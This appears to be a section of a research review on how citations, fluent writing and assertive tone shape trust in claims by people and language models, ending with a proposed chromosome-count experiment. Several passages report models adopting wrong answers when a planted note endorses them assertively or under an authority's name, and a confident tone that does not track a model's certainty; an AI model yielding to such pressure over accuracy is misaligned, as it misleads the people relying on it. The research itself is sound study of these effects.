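Researchers can also leave the texts as they are and estimate the effect of each property from many comparisons. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, had people ask their own questions, read answers from two anonymous models with web search, and vote for the better one. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models and fitted a model of this form:

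log odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + Σ β (x_A − x_B)

Here s is each model's general strength, x is a feature of its answer, such as length, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning votes. The researchers put the feature differences on a common scale so that they could compare the coefficients.

For about 800 conversations, a language model labelled whether the cited page supported each claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. An advantage of one unit in the number of supporting citations raises an otherwise evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57.2% (coefficient 0.29). The same advantage in irrelevant citations raises it to 56.7% (coefficient 0.27). The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

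This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people reward citations without checking them. Voters also preferred longer answers, with a coefficient of 0.334. If thorough answers contain more citations of both kinds and people like thoroughness, both citation coefficients could be positive even if nobody looked at a citation. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and call for controlled experiments.

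### Assigning citations at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had about 300 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. The citations were the top Google results for the answer for some people and came from a different participant's question for others. The software added them after ChatGPT had written the answer, so they couldn't affect its wording.

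Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The effect of random citations was 0.27 points smaller, so they raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. A gain of 0.13 points is weak evidence for this, and they don't report a direct test across all answers. The regression also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes every effect look more certain than it is.

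The lower trust in random citations is also hard to explain. The citations appeared as plain numbers, and participants had to move the mouse over one to see its web address, which they did for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. If random citations lowered trust only when checked, trust in the checked answers would have to fall by about 2.7 points to produce the average drop of 0.27. But checked answers with random citations still had an average trust rating of 7.55, and the researchers found no lasting loss of trust after a check. Part of the difference may therefore be chance, since only 87 people saw random citations and 110 saw relevant ones.

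The experiment's best-supported result is that adding citations can raise trust in text written without them. It can't show whether that trust became more justified, because nobody checked whether the answers were accurate or whether the relevant pages supported them.

### Crossing accuracy, explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) controlled accuracy in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They wrote responses to questions with two possible answers, varying whether the response was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included three links to sources. Each of 308 people answered eight questions, one with each of the eight combinations. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got them right unaided.

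The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model, and how they rated its justification from 1 to 7:

| Response included | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Justification when right | Justification when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

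Explanations without sources had the same average rating whether they supported a right answer or a wrong one. A rating of how well a response is justified can therefore be useless for telling whether it is true. Explanations also made people more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong.

Links to sources helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When an answer came without an explanation, links raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. This happened even though people opened a link in only about 28% of these cases.

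The best kind of response depends on how often the model is right. If it is right half the time, people answer correctly 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If it is right 90% of the time, they answer correctly 69.2% of the time with sources alone and 72.1% with explanations alone, because following the model then usually leads to the right answer.

All the links came from the search product Perplexity and were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to pages that don't support the answer might not help as much. The explanations added length, detail and reasoning together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of fluent writing. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.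 People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself.

### The same false claim with and without a citation

A matched-text experiment changes one part of a passage and keeps the rest. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, built a collection of 82,000 false claims, such as a wrong founding year for the Backstreet Boys. Each claim appears alone, with an invented attribution to a random source, and with an invented attribution to a source that fits the topic. The readers were three language models, and GPT-4.1 judged whether their responses contained falsehoods:

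| Model | No citation | Random source | Fitting source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

Invented citations raised the rate for every model, but some of the increase may come from the grading. GPT-4.1 had no internet access and could mark a response as false because its citation seemed implausible, even though its instructions were to judge the claim. This would inflate the rate most for random sources, where the rates are highest. GPT-4.1 was also only 75.2% accurate on a separate test of spotting falsehoods.

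Because the collection contains only false claims, the experiment can't show whether a citation makes a model more likely to agree with false claims in particular or with any claim. It also doesn't measure how people respond.

### Changing the tone but not the answer

Readers may also take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested this on a language model by adding a note in favour of a wrong answer to a question. It varied how assertively the note was worded and who signed it, and kept the rest of the paragraph fixed. Assertive wording raised the error rate by 16 percentage points when the note gave no reasons and by 27 when it gave false ones. Attributing the note to an authority, such as a professor of the subject, raised the rate by about 10 and 25 points respectively.

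The model's error rate was 0.9% without a note. With a note after the answer options, it was 6.6% when the note was hedged and came from another participant, and 49.9% when it was assertive and came from the session's organiser. These results come from one model in one language, and with a second set of wordings only the effect of assertiveness was reliable.

*AfriSyCo* (2026) separates the effect of endorsing an answer from the effect of mentioning it. Over three follow-up turns, models chose a suggested answer at least once in 67.8% of cases when the wording endorsed it, 27.6% when the wording mentioned but disavowed it, and 14.5% when the model only received a neutral request to reconsider. Most of the effect therefore came from the endorsement.

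In a survey in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), people rated how assertive a model's explanations sounded. The model had written them at three levels of assertiveness, and the ratings matched the intended levels. But assertiveness scores from a separate model had a correlation of only 0.064 with the language model's internal certainty, so readers could infer almost nothing from a confident tone about how sure the model was. The survey doesn't show whether a confident tone made people more likely to believe a claim or less likely to check it.

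Changing the tone of a claim can also change whether its source supports it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests medical answers that quote their sources, counts it as an overstatement when the source says doctors "may consider" a treatment and the answer says they "should". Experimenters who make a sentence more assertive therefore have to check again that its source supports it, because otherwise they may be varying both tone and support.

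### Statements that are likely but false

Truth and text probability usually go together in simple statements, which makes it hard to tell which of them a measure is detecting. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found sets of statements in which they pull apart. One set says that a city is in a certain country, and another gives the English meaning of a Spanish word. The researchers then added "not" to each statement and measured the correlation between its truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it:

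| Statements | Original | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and their meanings | 0.95 | −0.89 |

The reversal occurs because a model tends to continue "The city of Paris is not in" with "France", the country most closely associated with Paris. Ranking the original statements by probability would be a good test of truth, but ranking the negated ones would put many false statements above true ones.

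Marks and Tegmark also made a set of 10,000 texts that aren't factual claims. Each ends with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. They trained probes on a model's hidden states to distinguish the two endings, then tested them on true and false statements. These probes did well on sets where true statements tended to be more probable, and worse than chance on some sets where they didn't. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, so the hidden states must contain information about truth beyond how likely the text is.

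Newer datasets address remaining weaknesses. A probe could learn to detect the word "not", so *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) includes more natural contradictions, such as "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon." *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds statements about invented things, whose truth nobody can determine and which a measure must distinguish from ordinary falsehoods. It also keeps each statement and its negation in the same data split, so that a probe is never trained on one and tested on the other.

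None of these collections gives sources for its statements, so they can separate truth from likelihood but not from verifiability. Marks and Tegmark note that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief either.

### A design that crosses all three properties

An experiment could vary fluency, support and truth independently by swapping sources between claims. Painter's 1923 paper supports the wrong count of 48 human chromosomes, and Tjio and Levan's supports the correct count of 46. Two claims and two sources give four combinations:

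| Claim | Source cited | True | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 chromosomes | Tjio and Levan | yes | yes |
| 46 chromosomes | Painter | yes | no |
| 48 chromosomes | Painter | no | yes |
| 48 chromosomes | Tjio and Levan | no | no |

Each combination would appear in a fluent version ("A normal human body cell contains 46 chromosomes") and a clumsy one ("Normal human body cell it contain chromosomes 46"), which makes eight conditions. Both versions have eight words because length can affect people's ratings and automatic grading. Naboulsi's experiment included a length-matched prompt for the same reason. Each claim would appear with both sources, so readers couldn't tell from the claim or the source's name alone whether the claim has support.

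The experiment would need many such pairs of claims, and each reader should see only one version from each pair. The sources should be short extracts without dates, since a date such as 1923 could make readers doubt a claim about biology. Readers would rate each sentence's overall quality and how likely it is to be true, then open the extract and decide whether it supports the sentence. The software would time that decision.

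Comparing fluent and clumsy versions of the same claim and source would show whether writing quality affects judgements of support. The important question is whether it makes readers worse at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Here are invented percentages of sentences that readers judge to have support:

| Version | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
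| Fluent | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Clumsy | 85% | 20% | 65 points |

These results would mean that fluency mostly causes readers to accept claims that the source doesn't support. If the fluent figures were 95% and 30% instead, the difference would still be 65 points, and fluency would make readers slightly more willing to accept claims, whether or not the source supports them, without making them worse at checking.

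Comparing true and false claims with equal support from the extract would show whether readers rely on what they already know instead of the extract. If readers are asked only whether the extract supports a claim, the claim's truth should not affect their answers. Comparing supported and unsupported versions of the same false claim would show how much a mistaken source increases readers' belief in it.

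If fluency raised the overall quality ratings by 1.2 points and support raised them by only 0.1, the ratings would mainly measure writing quality. Adding versions with no citation would test whether people trust a claim more when it has a citation, even one that doesn't support it. Search Arena and the experiment by Ding and colleagues leave this question partly open.

The experiment would need about 3,200 judgements, 400 in each of the eight conditions. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points near 50% requires about 1,600 independent judgements at each level, and each of the three main comparisons can use all the data. Detecting a five-point change in readers' ability to tell supported from unsupported claims would take about four times as many judgements. Collecting several judgements from each person would raise these numbers further, because judgements from the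 same person aren't fully independent.

The same sentences could test a language model's confidence. Its token probabilities would almost certainly be higher for the fluent versions, so the test should compare 46 with 48 in the same wording. Negated versions ("does not contain 48 chromosomes") would show whether the probabilities track truth or only familiar associations. To test whether they also depend on the supporting evidence, the researchers would have to put the extract in the prompt and check whether the probability of 46 falls when the extract is Painter's.
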